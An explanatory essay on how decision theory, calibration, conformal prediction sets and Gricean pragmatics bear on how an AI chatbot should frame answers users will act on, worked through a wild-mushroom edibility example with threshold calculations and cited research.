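# Best guess or safe action: how an AI should answer when the user will act on it

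## The most probable answer and the safest action

A forager photographs a wild mushroom and asks an AI chatbot whether it is edible. The forager is asking for a fact, but will use it to decide whether to eat the mushroom. That decision depends on how likely the mushroom is to be edible and on how much worse it is to eat a deadly one than to go without. People face the same kind of choice when they describe a headache and wonder whether to see a doctor, or paste in a link from an unexpected email and wonder whether to click. The harmless explanation is often the most probable, but that alone doesn't mean they should act on it. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, provides a way to work out when they should.

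A *best guess* is an answer that names only the possibility the model rates most probable. (The technical name is an argmax report, after the mathematical operation that picks the option with the highest value.) If a model assigns 95% to "edible" and 5% to "deadly", its best guess is "edible", and the reply leaves out the 5% chance of "deadly".

### The forager's decision problem

How much the 5% matters depends on the *decision problem*, which consists of the actions open to the user, the possible states of the world, and the value of each action in each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the idea with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when it might rain. The forager can eat the mushroom or leave it, and the mushroom is either edible or deadly. Here is the forager's problem with invented numbers, where one unit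 is the value of a good meal.

| | Edible (95%) | Deadly (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | +1 | −1000 | −49.05 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. For eating the mushroom, that is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1000) = 0.95 − 50 = −49.05. The answer "edible" is right 95% of the time, but a forager who acts on it does far worse, on average, than one who throws every such mushroom away.

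The −1000 is a *loss*, a number for how bad an outcome is for the person who acts. The zero for leaving is only a reference point, since adding the same amount to every value in the table doesn't change which action is best. The sizes of the gaps between values do matter. In the umbrella example, suppose the chance of rain is 60%. If carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0 and walking dry and unencumbered 10, then taking it has an expected value of 5 and leaving it 4. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking it is worth 4 and leaving it 4.4. The walker ranks the outcomes in the same order both times, but should now leave the umbrella at home. An adviser therefore needs to know roughly how much worse poisoning is than a missed dinner, not only that it is worse.

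### The action threshold

The calculation generalises easily. Let p be the probability that acting is right, B the gain from acting when it is right, and L the loss from acting when it is wrong, both measured against not acting. Then:

- Acting has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)L, and not acting has a value of 0.
- Acting is better when pB > (1 − p)L.
- Collecting the terms in p gives p(L + B) > L, or p > L/(L + B).

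The quantity L/(L + B) is the *action threshold*, the probability above which acting has a better expected result than not acting. For the forager it is 1000/1001, or about 99.9%. If the forager has a 95% chance of being right, the 5% risk of being wrong is about fifty times the maximum acceptable risk.

Two physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, worked out this threshold for medical treatment in the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Multiplying top and bottom by H gives the same formula, H/(H + B). *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses it in the case of a student who may drop out of university. The loss is 100 for giving unneeded academic support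 and 1,000 for failing to support a student who then drops out, so the threshold for stepping in is 100/1,100, or about 9%.

In that example, acting is the cautious option, so the threshold for acting is far below one half. If the student has a 20% chance of dropping out, the best guess is that they will stay, but the university should still offer support. A best guess given alone can therefore lead someone to take an action they should avoid, as with the mushroom, or to miss one they should take.

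The threshold can be used even though nobody knows the right number for a death. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) argues that clinicians rarely use the threshold mainly because they have to put a number on every harm in advance. It suggests starting from the probability and asking how the harms would have to compare. When a patient has a 20% chance of needing treatment, (1 − p)/p is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so treatment makes sense only if failing to treat a patient who needs it is at least four times as bad as treating one who does not. By the same reasoning, eating the mushroom makes sense only if dying is less than 19 times as bad as missing a meal. Dying is clearly worse than that, and the advice not to eat would stand even if the −1000 overstated the harm by a factor of fifty.

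Making the loss infinite goes too far in the other direction. The *Introduction* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* does this with a photograph that a classifier rates as 20% likely to show a death cap, a deadly species. Eating the mushroom has an infinite expected loss and discarding it a loss of 0.8, so the reader should discard it, which is plainly the right advice at 20%. But an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the same calculation would also rule out eating a mushroom from the supermarket. With a finite loss, the advice can change as the evidence improves. If the risk of a deadly mushroom fell to 1 in 10,000, eating it would have an expected value of 0.9999 − 0.1, or about +0.9.

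This is why the *safe action* means what the user should do given the probabilities and how bad each error would be, which isn't always what looks most cautious. It may be to go ahead, to wait, or to get more evidence. Gutmann (2025), in a University of Edinburgh course, presents expected loss alongside the minimax principle, a stricter rule that ignores probabilities and picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. A forager following minimax leaves every mushroom that has any chance of being deadly. At a 5% chance, minimizing expected loss also means leaving the mushroom, so the example doesn't depend on which rule is used.

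### The same guess for a different user

Suppose the person who sends the photograph only wants to label it for an album. A correct label is worth +1 and a wrong one −1, since somebody will have to fix it later. The threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The label "edible" has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the best guess serves this person well.

*Classification Trees*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, explains the general rule. If only the error rate counts, the most probable class is the best prediction. Under any other measure of loss, one should pick the prediction with the lowest expected loss. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the same rule for a table that lists a loss for each combination of predicted and true class. A best guess is therefore the right output when all mistakes are equally bad, as in the album example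 but not the dinner one.

The scoring for FungiCLEF 2024, a mushroom recognition contest described on the ImageCLEF website, reflects this difference. Programs received several scores, which represented different decision problems. One score gave a penalty of 1 for any wrong species. Another gave a penalty of 100 for calling a poisonous species edible, 1 for calling an edible species poisonous, and 0 for confusing two edible species or two poisonous ones. If the forager's photograph has a 5% chance of showing a poisonous species, then under the second score the expected penalty is 0.05 × 100 = 5 for answering "edible" and 0.95 for answering "poisonous". To get the best score from the same photograph, a program should name an edible species under the first score, which suits the album, and a poisonous species under the second, which suits the kitchen.

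Best guesses also depend on how finely the question divides the possibilities, which is a weakness even before we consider the harm a wrong answer could do. Suppose a model gives 40% to one edible mushroom species and 20% to each of three poisonous ones. Its best guess at the species is the edible one, even though it gives a 60% probability that the mushroom is poisonous. A user who asks "what is this?" may be about to decide whether to eat it.

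### Forms a reply can take

A chatbot has other options than a best guess. For the forager they might look like this.

| Form of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Best guess | "It is a field mushroom, which is edible." |
| Probability | "95% likely to be edible, 5% likely to be deadly." |
| List of possibilities | "A field mushroom or a death cap." |
| Advice on action | "Do not eat it." |
| Request for more evidence | "Please photograph the gills and the base of the stem." |
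| Abstention | "I can't identify this from a photograph." |
| Mixture | "Probably a field mushroom, but a death cap can look similar. Don't eat it unless an expert has checked it." |

The forager can compare a model's probability with the threshold, provided the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often its answers turn out right. Of all the mushrooms that a calibrated model rates 95% likely to be edible, about 95% are. Calibration is hard to confirm at a threshold of 99.9%. A tester would have to see roughly 3,000 cleared mushrooms in a row without a deadly one to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 cleared mushrooms are deadly.

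A list of possible species shows the dangerous alternative and is more likely than a single name to include the right species. The best classifier that *FungiTastic* (2024) tested on its full mushroom collection ranked the right species first about 70% of the time and among its top three about 83% of the time. A *prediction set* is a stricter kind of list, built to include the right answer with a stated frequency, such as 99%. Neither kind of list shows how likely each entry is, though that may not matter much to a forager when one of the entries is a death cap.

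An adviser who recommends an action weighs the possible errors for the user, and so has to assume how bad each one would be. This is easy for a deadly mushroom but harder for many other questions. Yamin and colleagues train models to detect when a prompt doesn't say how bad one kind of error would be. In their scheme, the correct response is then to report the probability, identify the missing information and make no decision.

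Asking for more evidence is a third possible action. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), also by Pauker and Kassirer, replaces the single threshold with two. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat above the upper one. Suppose the forager can show the mushroom to an expert who never makes a mistake, and the time and trouble are as bad as losing a tenth of a meal. The forager then gets to eat 95% of the time, so the plan is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, which is better than either eating now or leaving the mushroom. But if the expert passed more than 1.7% of deadly mushrooms as edible, and the forager ate whatever the expert passed, the forager would do better to leave the mushroom alone.

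*Abstention* means declining to give an answer. Researchers tend to apply the term strictly. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a test of systems that answer questions about their surroundings, counts any candidate answer as an answer, however heavily the system hedges it. Abstaining can also be penalized. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) score a correct answer +1, a wrong answer −L and a needless refusal −C, because the user will have to look for help elsewhere. Answering then beats refusing when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is at least (L − C)/(L + 1). With L = 3 and no penalty for refusing, this threshold is 75%, the same figure that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses in a prompt to models. A refusal penalty of 2 lowers it to 25%. With L = 1000, the same penalty lowers it only from 99.9% to 99.7%. The harm of being unhelpful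 is therefore a good reason to guess when mistakes are minor, but a very poor one when they can kill.

Mixtures are the most flexible form, and some keep the best guess but mark it as a guess. One prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) tells a model that doesn't know the answer to say so and then add its best guess. A *forced choice*, which is a test or prompt that makes the model pick one option and bars questions and caveats, rules all of this out. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that even in free-form replies, models typically answered more than 95% of the time and rarely refused or asked clarifying questions, although some of the questions were ambiguous.

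### A true reply and a good act

We can judge any of these replies by whether it is true or by whether it leads the user to a good action. Discussions of AI accuracy often don't distinguish between these two standards.

Weather forecasters have long made this distinction. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes a forecast's quality, or how well it matches what happened, from its value, or how much it benefits the people who use it to make decisions. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value"; they gain it by influencing decisions. Over many such mushrooms, the answer "edible" has high quality because it is right 95% of the time, but it has negative value for a forager who would otherwise have left them alone.

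Suppose the mushroom really is edible, the chatbot says so, and the forager eats it and enjoys it. Eating it was still a bad decision, because a decision should be judged by what the forager could know beforehand, and that included a 5% chance of death.

The opposite case, a false reply that leads to a good act, is easy to find in data for training classifiers. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* dataset, which draws on a field guide, sorts its samples into edible and poisonous, and counts those of unknown edibility as poisonous. *FungiTastic* also labels non-edible species as poisonous, because they too can cause serious health problems. In both datasets, "poisonous" effectively means "do not eat", which suits a forager but would not suit a doctor whose patient has already eaten the mushroom and who needs to know whether there is a poison to treat.

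A chatbot can advise someone not to eat a mushroom without calling it poisonous. It can consistently say "Probably edible, but don't eat it" when the probability that the mushroom is edible is 95% and the threshold for eating it is 99.9%.

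## Which form of answer helps users with different stakes

People who send a chatbot a photograph of a mushroom often don't say what they will do with the reply. Suppose three people send the same photograph: an album keeper who wants to label it, a forager who wants to eat the mushroom, and a gardener who must decide whether to dig it up from a lawn where a dog plays. Leaving an edible mushroom saves the gardener one unit of effort. Leaving a deadly one risks a harm that the gardener puts at only nine units, because the dog would probably ignore it. The gardener's action threshold for leaving it is therefore a 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, probability that it is edible.

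| User | Action threshold | If the model gives 95% for "edible" | If the model gives 80% for "edible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Album keeper | 50% | Label it edible | Label it edible |
| Gardener | 90% | Leave it | Dig it up |
| Forager | 99.9% | Don't eat it | Don't eat it |

The best guess is "edible" in both columns. The three users can learn from it only that the mushroom is more likely to be edible than not, which is enough only for the album keeper. The gardener needs to know which column applies. The forager can't tell whether the probability is one of those in the columns or 99.99%, which would be high enough to make eating the mushroom reasonable.

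### One probability for every user

A calibrated probability helps users with different stakes, even if the model has no information about who is asking. Of all the mushrooms that a calibrated model rates 95% likely to be edible, 95% are edible. Users can therefore work out the average result of any action across those mushrooms, whatever losses they have in mind. Each user can then compare the same probability with their own threshold for acting.

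Richard Rudner argued that scientists must make value judgments, because they can't decide that the evidence for a hypothesis is strong enough without considering how bad a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Suppose tests on a sample make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough to inoculate pet monkeys but not children, and nobody can tell from the hypothesis alone who will get the vaccine.

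Palmer and Richardson compared two kinds of European rain forecast from the summer of 2014. One was a single detailed forecast. The other was an ensemble, a set of forecasts that gives the probability of rain as the share of them that predict it. They assumed users could pay a cost C to avoid a loss L, and so should take precautions when the probability of rain exceeds C/L. The ensemble was worth more at every value of C/L. For users with a very low or very high C/L, the single forecast was worth no more than knowing how often it usually rains. The two forecasts came from different model runs, so the form of the answer wasn't the only difference. But Palmer and Richardson report that the single forecast becomes more valuable when forecasters attach probabilities based on its past errors.

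Users can also combine a probability with their own evidence. A 95% chance of being edible is odds of 19 to 1. Suppose the forager finds a sac at the base of the stem that the photograph didn't show, and such sacs are 50 times as common among deadly specimens as among edible ones. If this evidence doesn't overlap with what the model picked up from the photograph, the odds become 19 to 50, or a 28% chance of being edible. A best guess gives the forager no number to start from. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, warn that people with extra evidence can do worse if they trust even a calibrated model over that evidence, because the calibration covers only the evidence the model had.

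### Advice depends on the adviser's assumptions

Most actions are all or nothing, even when the person acting has only a probability to go on. Jeffrey gives the example of a skater who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, but who "cannot arrange to fall in only part way" if it breaks. Someone has to turn the probability into a yes or a no, and an adviser who does this for the user may misjudge how much the user would lose from a mistake.

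A wrong assumption about the user's threshold matters only when the probability falls between the assumed threshold and the real one. If a chatbot treats everyone as a forager, it tells the gardener to dig up a mushroom that is 95% likely to be edible. Leaving it would have been worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so the gardener loses half a unit. If the probability were 80%, the same advice would have been right for both the forager and the gardener. When the losses are unknown or in dispute, an adviser can safely recommend an action if the probability is on the same side of every plausible threshold. Otherwise, the adviser should ask what the user plans to do, or give the probability and leave the choice to the user.

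### The reject option

Engineers who build classifiers call abstention the *reject option*. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for using it. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should answer when 1 − p is less than c and reject otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and c = 0.2. The classifier names a class when its probability is above 80% and rejects when neither class reaches that level. Its output is the same whether the probability is 88% or 96%. With two classes, rejection is useful only if c is below one half, because the more probable class is right at least half the time.

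With c = 0.2, this rule would call the forager's mushroom edible, because it counts every wrong answer as equally bad. If the errors differ, each answer needs its own threshold. Suppose that a rejection sends the forager to the infallible expert of the previous section, at a cost of a tenth of a meal. With a 5% chance that the mushroom is deadly, the expected losses are:

- "Edible": 0.05 × 1000 = 50
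- "Deadly": 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, for the meals missed
- Rejection: 0.1

The classifier should decline to label this mushroom "edible" or "deadly". It should answer "edible" only when the chance that a mushroom is deadly is below 0.01%, and "deadly" only when that chance is above 90%.

These figures assume that the forager goes to the expert. A forager who instead throws away every mushroom the classifier declines to identify loses 0.95 on average, the same as if the classifier had said "deadly". One who takes "I can't tell" as permission to try a bite loses far more. The value of an abstention depends on what the user does next, so a chatbot that declines to identify a mushroom has good reason to add that the user shouldn't eat it.

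### What more evidence is worth

If a chatbot can't tell from one photograph whether a mushroom is safe to eat, it can ask for better evidence. Suppose a test flags 99.9% of deadly mushrooms and passes 90% of edible ones. Here is how it would sort 100,000 mushrooms like the forager's.

| | Edible | Deadly |
|---|---|---|
| Test passes it | 85,500 | 5 |
| Test flags it | 9,500 | 4,995 |

Out of 100,000 mushrooms, a forager who eats only those that pass the test gets 85,500 good meals and 5 poisonings. The average value per mushroom is (85,500 − 5 × 1000)/100,000 = 0.805 before any deduction for testing, compared with 0 for never eating and −49.05 for eating mushrooms untested. About 1 in 17,000 of the mushrooms that pass is deadly, well below the forager's limit of 1 in 1,001.

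The *value of information* is the difference between the best expected result with the evidence and the best without it. Without the test, the forager does best to leave the mushroom, which is worth 0, so the test is worth 0.805. The forager should use it if it costs less than about four-fifths of a good meal. A perfect test would be worth 0.95.

Of the 14,495 flagged mushrooms, 9,500 (66%) are edible, so the best guess is still "edible" even after a flag. A chatbot that gave only best guesses would say "edible" before the test, after a pass and after a flag, although the forager should eat the mushroom only after a pass.

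The same test is worth nothing to the album keeper, who would write "edible" whatever the result, because even a flagged mushroom is 66% likely to be edible. It is worth about 0.35 to the gardener, who would have reason to dig up a flagged mushroom. Evidence has value only if it could change what the user does, so a chatbot that asks everyone for a second photograph wastes some people's time.

Missing a deadly mushroom also matters far more than wrongly flagging an edible one. If the test flagged only 99% of deadly specimens, its value to the forager would fall from 0.805 to 0.355. At 98%, eating after a pass would have an expected value of −0.145, so the forager would do better to ignore the test and leave the mushroom alone. Missing one more percentage point of the deadly mushrooms lowers the test's value as much as wrongly flagging about 53 more percentage points of the edible ones.

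### Prediction sets and the least bad worst case

A prediction set gives the user a list of possible answers in place of a probability. Hullman and colleagues describe the usual way to build one, split conformal prediction. A developer takes, say, 999 examples that the model didn't train on and notes the probability the model gave the right answer in each. For a 95% target, the developer ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 950th. If that probability is 7%, every future set will include each answer the model gives a probability of at least 7%.

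In that case the set for the forager's photograph would contain only "edible", because the model gives "deadly" a probability of 5%. A 99% target uses the 990th probability, and if that is 2%, the set becomes "edible or deadly". The target can therefore determine whether the forager sees "deadly" at all, so somebody has to choose it with the forager's losses in mind.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, proved that a well-designed prediction set contains everything one kind of risk-averse user needs to make a decision. This user wants the best result they can count on with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and ignores how bad the other 5% could be. The user finds each action's worst result across the outcomes in the set, then picks the action whose worst result is least bad.

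They tested the rule on chest X-rays, with this table of how good each action is for each condition.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose the set is "normal or COVID-19". The worst results are 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics, 2 for quarantine and 4 for more testing, so the rule picks more testing. If the set contained only "normal", the rule would pick "no action".

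When Kiyani and colleagues instead maximized expected value using calibrated probabilities, the choice was "no action" for over 60% of the patients who had COVID-19. Their worst-case rule, with sets built for 98% coverage, brought this below 10% and lowered the average value by less than 5%. These results are weaker evidence against relying on probabilities than they appear, because much of the problem comes from the values in the table. The table makes a missed case only moderately worse than an unneeded test, so for a patient who is either normal or has COVID-19, no action has the highest expected value until the chance of COVID-19 passes 43%. If a missed case is worse than that, it should have a lower value in the table.

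Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, ran the experiment again, counting the most serious errors as ten times as bad. By their figures, doing nothing is best for the same patient only while the chance of COVID-19 is below about 6%. They also found the worst-case rule flawed because it ignores anything outside the set, however terrible. Under that rule, the forager whose 95% set contains only "edible" would eat the mushroom. Their correction takes the worst loss inside the set and, if the worst loss outside is larger, adds the difference multiplied by the permitted error rate. If a good meal counts as a loss of 0, leaving the mushroom as 1 and poisoning as 1,001, then eating scores 0 + 0.05 × 1,001 = 50.05 and leaving scores 1, so the forager leaves it.

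On the X-rays with tenfold losses, the original rule did badly as the permitted error rate rose, while the corrected rule almost eliminated the critical mistakes. Once the loss table reflected how bad the errors were, minimizing expected loss with calibrated probabilities gave nearly the same average loss as the corrected rule, which used sets.

### What 95% means for one mushroom

The 95% is an average over many cases. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 photographs show easy species and 50 show deadly lookalikes. Sets that include the right answer for every easy photograph and for none of the lookalikes still reach 95%. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe prediction sets as measuring the uncertainty for an individual patient. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to build the sets, which may not hold for a forager in another country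 or season.

No method can fully repair this. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains that a guarantee for each individual case is impossible without degenerate sets, which have no practical use. Calibration has a similar limit, since a group of mushrooms all rated 95% can contain an easy kind and a treacherous one.

Developers can get guarantees for narrower groups of cases. The forager would most want one for cases where the advice is to eat. In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) built sets whose 95% guarantee holds separately for each recommended action. On the chest X-rays, their method made fewer critical errors than the earlier one, but its sets contained an average of 3.37 of the four possible conditions, only slightly more than the earlier method's 3.25.

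With sets this large, choosing for the worst case can lead to the same action very often. In the X-ray table, any set that contains "normal" and at least one illness leads to more testing. If the set always contains every diagnosis, every patient gets the same advice whatever the X-ray shows. A forager whose set contains every possibility is back to using the minimax principle, which Jeffrey called "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". This happens when the forager wants a 99.9% set but has fewer than 999 examples to build it from, because the standard method then has to include every possibility.

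### Wrong probabilities and users who can't use them

The case for giving probabilities depends on calibration. Murphy showed in 1977 that reliable probability forecasts are worth more than yes-or-no forecasts for every value of C/L, the ratio of the cost of protecting against an event to the loss that protection would prevent. Unreliable probability forecasts can be worth less than yes-or-no forecasts for some users, but moderate unreliability seldom changed the result in the forecasts Murphy examined.

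The forager has much less room for error. If a model gives 99.95% when the true figure is 99.5%, the forager expects eating to be worth 0.9995 − 0.5, or about +0.5, but it is worth 0.995 − 5, or about −4. An error of less than half a percentage point, which would look excellent in most tests of calibration, can therefore lead the forager to eat when they shouldn't. The reject option has the same weakness. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule isn't appropriate when a model only estimates its confidence from data, as models do in practice.

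Full calibration is also hard to achieve when there are many possible answers, because the data needed grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) note this in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* and prove that a weaker condition, decision calibration, is enough for even a cautious user to act on the forecast as it stands. Decision calibration checks the probabilities against the choices that particular users would make with them, and one model can meet it for many users at once. Repairing a model for one user at a time is less promising because, as *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) points out, a correction that suits one set of losses may not suit another.

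Finally, a less informative answer can lead to a better decision when people can't or won't use a number. Hullman and colleagues consider people who round a large probability up to certainty and those who treat everything in a prediction set as equally likely. A forager who rounds a 95% chance of "edible" up to certainty eats the mushroom, while one who reads "edible or deadly" as an even chance greatly overestimates the risk but leaves the mushroom alone.

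A chatbot that doesn't know who is asking could reply: "It's about 95% likely to be edible. That's sure enough to label a photo, but not nearly sure enough to eat it." The album keeper and the forager can ignore the number, because the chatbot has already compared it with how sure each of them needs to be. The gardener, whose decision the reply doesn't cover, can use the number to make it.

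## What an answer implies about acting on it

A forager sends a chatbot a photograph and asks "Can I eat this?" The chatbot replies "It's a field mushroom." The forager will probably take that as permission to eat it, although the reply only names a species. *Pragmatics*, the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words, explains how people draw such conclusions. It also helps to show when a reply has misled them, even if every word of it is true.

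### Grice's cooperative speaker

The philosopher Paul Grice set out the classic account in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). People who talk to each other usually have some common purpose, and his *cooperative principle* tells each speaker to contribute what that purpose requires at that point. Under it Grice listed more specific rules, or maxims, in four groups:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
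- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Grice worded these rules as if people talked only to exchange information, but he added that this was too narrow, because people also talk to influence what others do.

Hearers draw conclusions by assuming that speakers follow the rules of conversation. *Paul Grice*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a *conversational implicature* as, roughly, a conclusion that depends on how a speaker put something and not only on what the words mean. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says "I am out of petrol" and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but mentioning it would be irrelevant if they believed it was shut. The driver therefore concludes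 that the passer-by thinks it is open, or at least that it may be.

What a speaker leaves out can also convey something. Grice imagines a teacher who recommends a pupil for a philosophy job by praising only the pupil's English and attendance. The reader knows that the teacher could say more and that a referee would normally mention a candidate's strengths, so the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. But someone advising on wild food would normally mention dangers, so a listener who hears of none is likely to conclude that the food is safe.

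Speakers can also signal that they don't know enough to answer fully. In another of Grice's examples, someone asks where a friend lives and the other person says "Somewhere in the South of France", which is less than the questioner needs. The questioner infers that the speaker doesn't know the town. A chatbot could likewise say "Some kind of white mushroom, but I can't tell which." If it says only "It's a field mushroom", the user has no sign that it is unsure.

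### Answers as solutions to decision problems

Grice admitted that he found relevance very hard to define. In *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, Van Rooy (2003) proposed measuring it with decision theory. People ask questions because the answers help them choose what to do, so the value of an answer, like that of any other evidence, is how much it raises the expected value of the best action.

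The same words can therefore be a good answer for one purpose and a poor one for another. Van Rooy borrows the example of Jill, who is asked where she is and says "Helsinki". Her answer satisfies a flight attendant as she steps off a plane, but it worries a taxi driver who is about to drop her off in the city, because Jill then needs to know which part of Helsinki she is in.

An answer *resolves* a decision problem, in van Rooy's sense, if one action is at least as good as every other in all the states of the world that the answer leaves open. For example, someone looking for an Italian newspaper needs to hear of only one shop that sells them. Taken literally, "edible" rules out every state except the one in which eating the mushroom is worth 1 and leaving it alone is worth 0. It resolves the forager's problem in favour of eating, and it seems to be worth 1 because the forager's best option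 before asking was worth 0. "Probably edible" rules out neither state, so it doesn't resolve the problem, though van Rooy notes that such a reply can still be relevant because it changes the probabilities. The overconfident reply therefore looks more helpful than the accurate one, even though eating the mushroom is a very bad bet if the chance that it is edible is really 95%.

Benz and van Rooij (2007), in *Optimal Assertions, and what they Implicate*, added the speaker's side of the exchange (van Rooij is the same person, with a different spelling). In their model, an expert and a questioner reason as follows:

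1. For each possible answer, the expert works out what the questioner would do after taking it literally.
2. From the answers they believe to be true, the expert picks one that leads to the action with the highest expected value.
3. The questioner knows that the expert chose in this way, and infers that the expert considers that action the best one.

They apply this to the driver without petrol. Going to the garage is worth 10 if it has petrol and −1 if it doesn't, and staying put is worth 0. If the driver will set off on hearing about the garage, a passer-by who knows whether it has petrol will mention it only if it does, so the driver can infer that it has petrol. Under a rule based only on how useful each answer would be to the driver, the driver would instead conclude that the garage is shut, because otherwise the passer-by would have said "the garage is open", which is more useful than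 "there is a garage".

### Why a bare best guess misleads

The forager can reason like the driver. The chatbot knows that the forager plans to eat the mushroom, and a cooperative adviser would mention any known danger big enough to change the best action. The reply "It's a field mushroom" mentions none, so the forager concludes that the chatbot knows of none. If the chatbot puts the chance that the mushroom is deadly at 5%, that conclusion is false, and the reply has misled the forager even if the mushroom turns out to be edible.

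An adviser who cared about the forager's interests would choose a reply that leads to eating only if the probability of "edible" were above the action threshold of 99.9%. A bare "edible" therefore implies a probability of at least 99.9% when the user is about to eat the mushroom. The same reply implies at least 90% for the gardener, whose threshold is 90%, and for the album keeper it implies only that "edible" is more likely than not. If a model puts the probability at 95% and answers "edible" to all three, it misleads only the forager.

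This reasoning depends on Benz and van Rooij's assumptions that the expert shares the questioner's interests and knows what decision the questioner faces. They also let the expert give only answers the expert is certain of, so an expert who is 95% sure a mushroom is edible can't simply say "edible". But the expert may be certain that it looks like a field mushroom, and saying so may still lead the forager to eat it, so truthfulness alone doesn't solve the problem.

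The questioner must also think the expert competent. *Conversational Implicatures* (Unger and Buschmeier, 2025) describes relevance theory, a successor to Grice's account, in which hearers presume that a message is as relevant as the speaker's abilities and preferences allow. A forager who doubts that the chatbot can recognise a death cap has no reason to be reassured when it gives no warning. The people who think the chatbot most competent are therefore most at risk from a best guess given without one.

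A cooperative speaker can't and shouldn't mention every danger. Grice noted that hearers may look for a special point in extra information, so a warning about death caps under a photograph of supermarket mushrooms might suggest that something is wrong with the packet. The action threshold gives a natural limit on which dangers to mention. A risk of 1 in 10,000 wouldn't change what the forager should do, so leaving it out doesn't mislead them about whether to eat.

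Joshi, Webber and Weischedel (1984) drew a similar conclusion about question-answering programs in *Preventing False Inferences*. They argued that if a system has reason to think that even a true and informative answer will lead the user to a false conclusion, it must add something to block that conclusion. Asked whether Sam is an associate professor, it should answer "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure", because most associate professors do. They limited this duty to false conclusions that the system can detect with the knowledge it already uses to answer. The forager's case falls within that limit, since a model that has compared "edible" at 95% with "deadly" at 5% needs no further search to find the danger.

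### Three defences of the bare answer

People who consult an expert usually want more than the literal answer to their question, so a user who asks only for the species may still need more than its name. Joshi and colleagues imagine a student who asks, near the end of term, whether they can drop a course. "No" is correct, but a student who is doing badly may conclude that there is no way out, when they could take an incomplete and ask for more time. Joshi and colleagues left for later work some harder cases, in which the direct answer is "yes" but the answer to the user's real goal is "no". "Is this edible?" is such a case when the probability is 95%.

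The objection has more force if the user asks "What is this?" and gives no sign of wanting to eat the mushroom. Grice's account requires both sides to share the background from which the hearer draws a conclusion, and here the user's purpose isn't part of that background. A warning may still be worth including. Suppose that reading the warning is as bad for an album keeper as losing a hundredth of a good meal, while a forager who eats the mushroom because of the species name loses the equivalent of 49.05 good meals on average. The warning then does more good than harm if it stops more than about 1 in 5,000 of the people who send such a photograph from eating the mushroom. It shouldn't replace the name, though. As van Rooy points out, an answer can settle a decision without addressing the question at all, and "Don't eat it" is no use to someone filling in an album.

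Another defence is that everyone knows a chatbot is only guessing. Guesses do follow looser rules than assertions. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2022) ask where Latif will go to law school. Of applicants with the same offers, 38% chose Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. "Yale" is a good guess, although it is more likely to be false than true. "Yale or Harvard" is also a good guess. But "not Yale" (62%) and "Yale, Stanford, or NYU" (70%) sound odd, although both are more likely to be true than "Yale".

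Dorst and Mandelkern explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. "Yale" rules out three schools, while "Yale or Harvard" rules out two but is more likely to be right. "Not Yale" and "Yale, Stanford, or NYU" each rule out only one school, and "Yale, Harvard, or Stanford" rules out just as many but is more likely to be right, with an 88% chance. Linnemann and Azhar (2024) note in *Better permissible guesses* that, on this view, the guesses a person may make depend on how they weigh the two aims. Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, keeps the trade-off but argues for calculating it differently.

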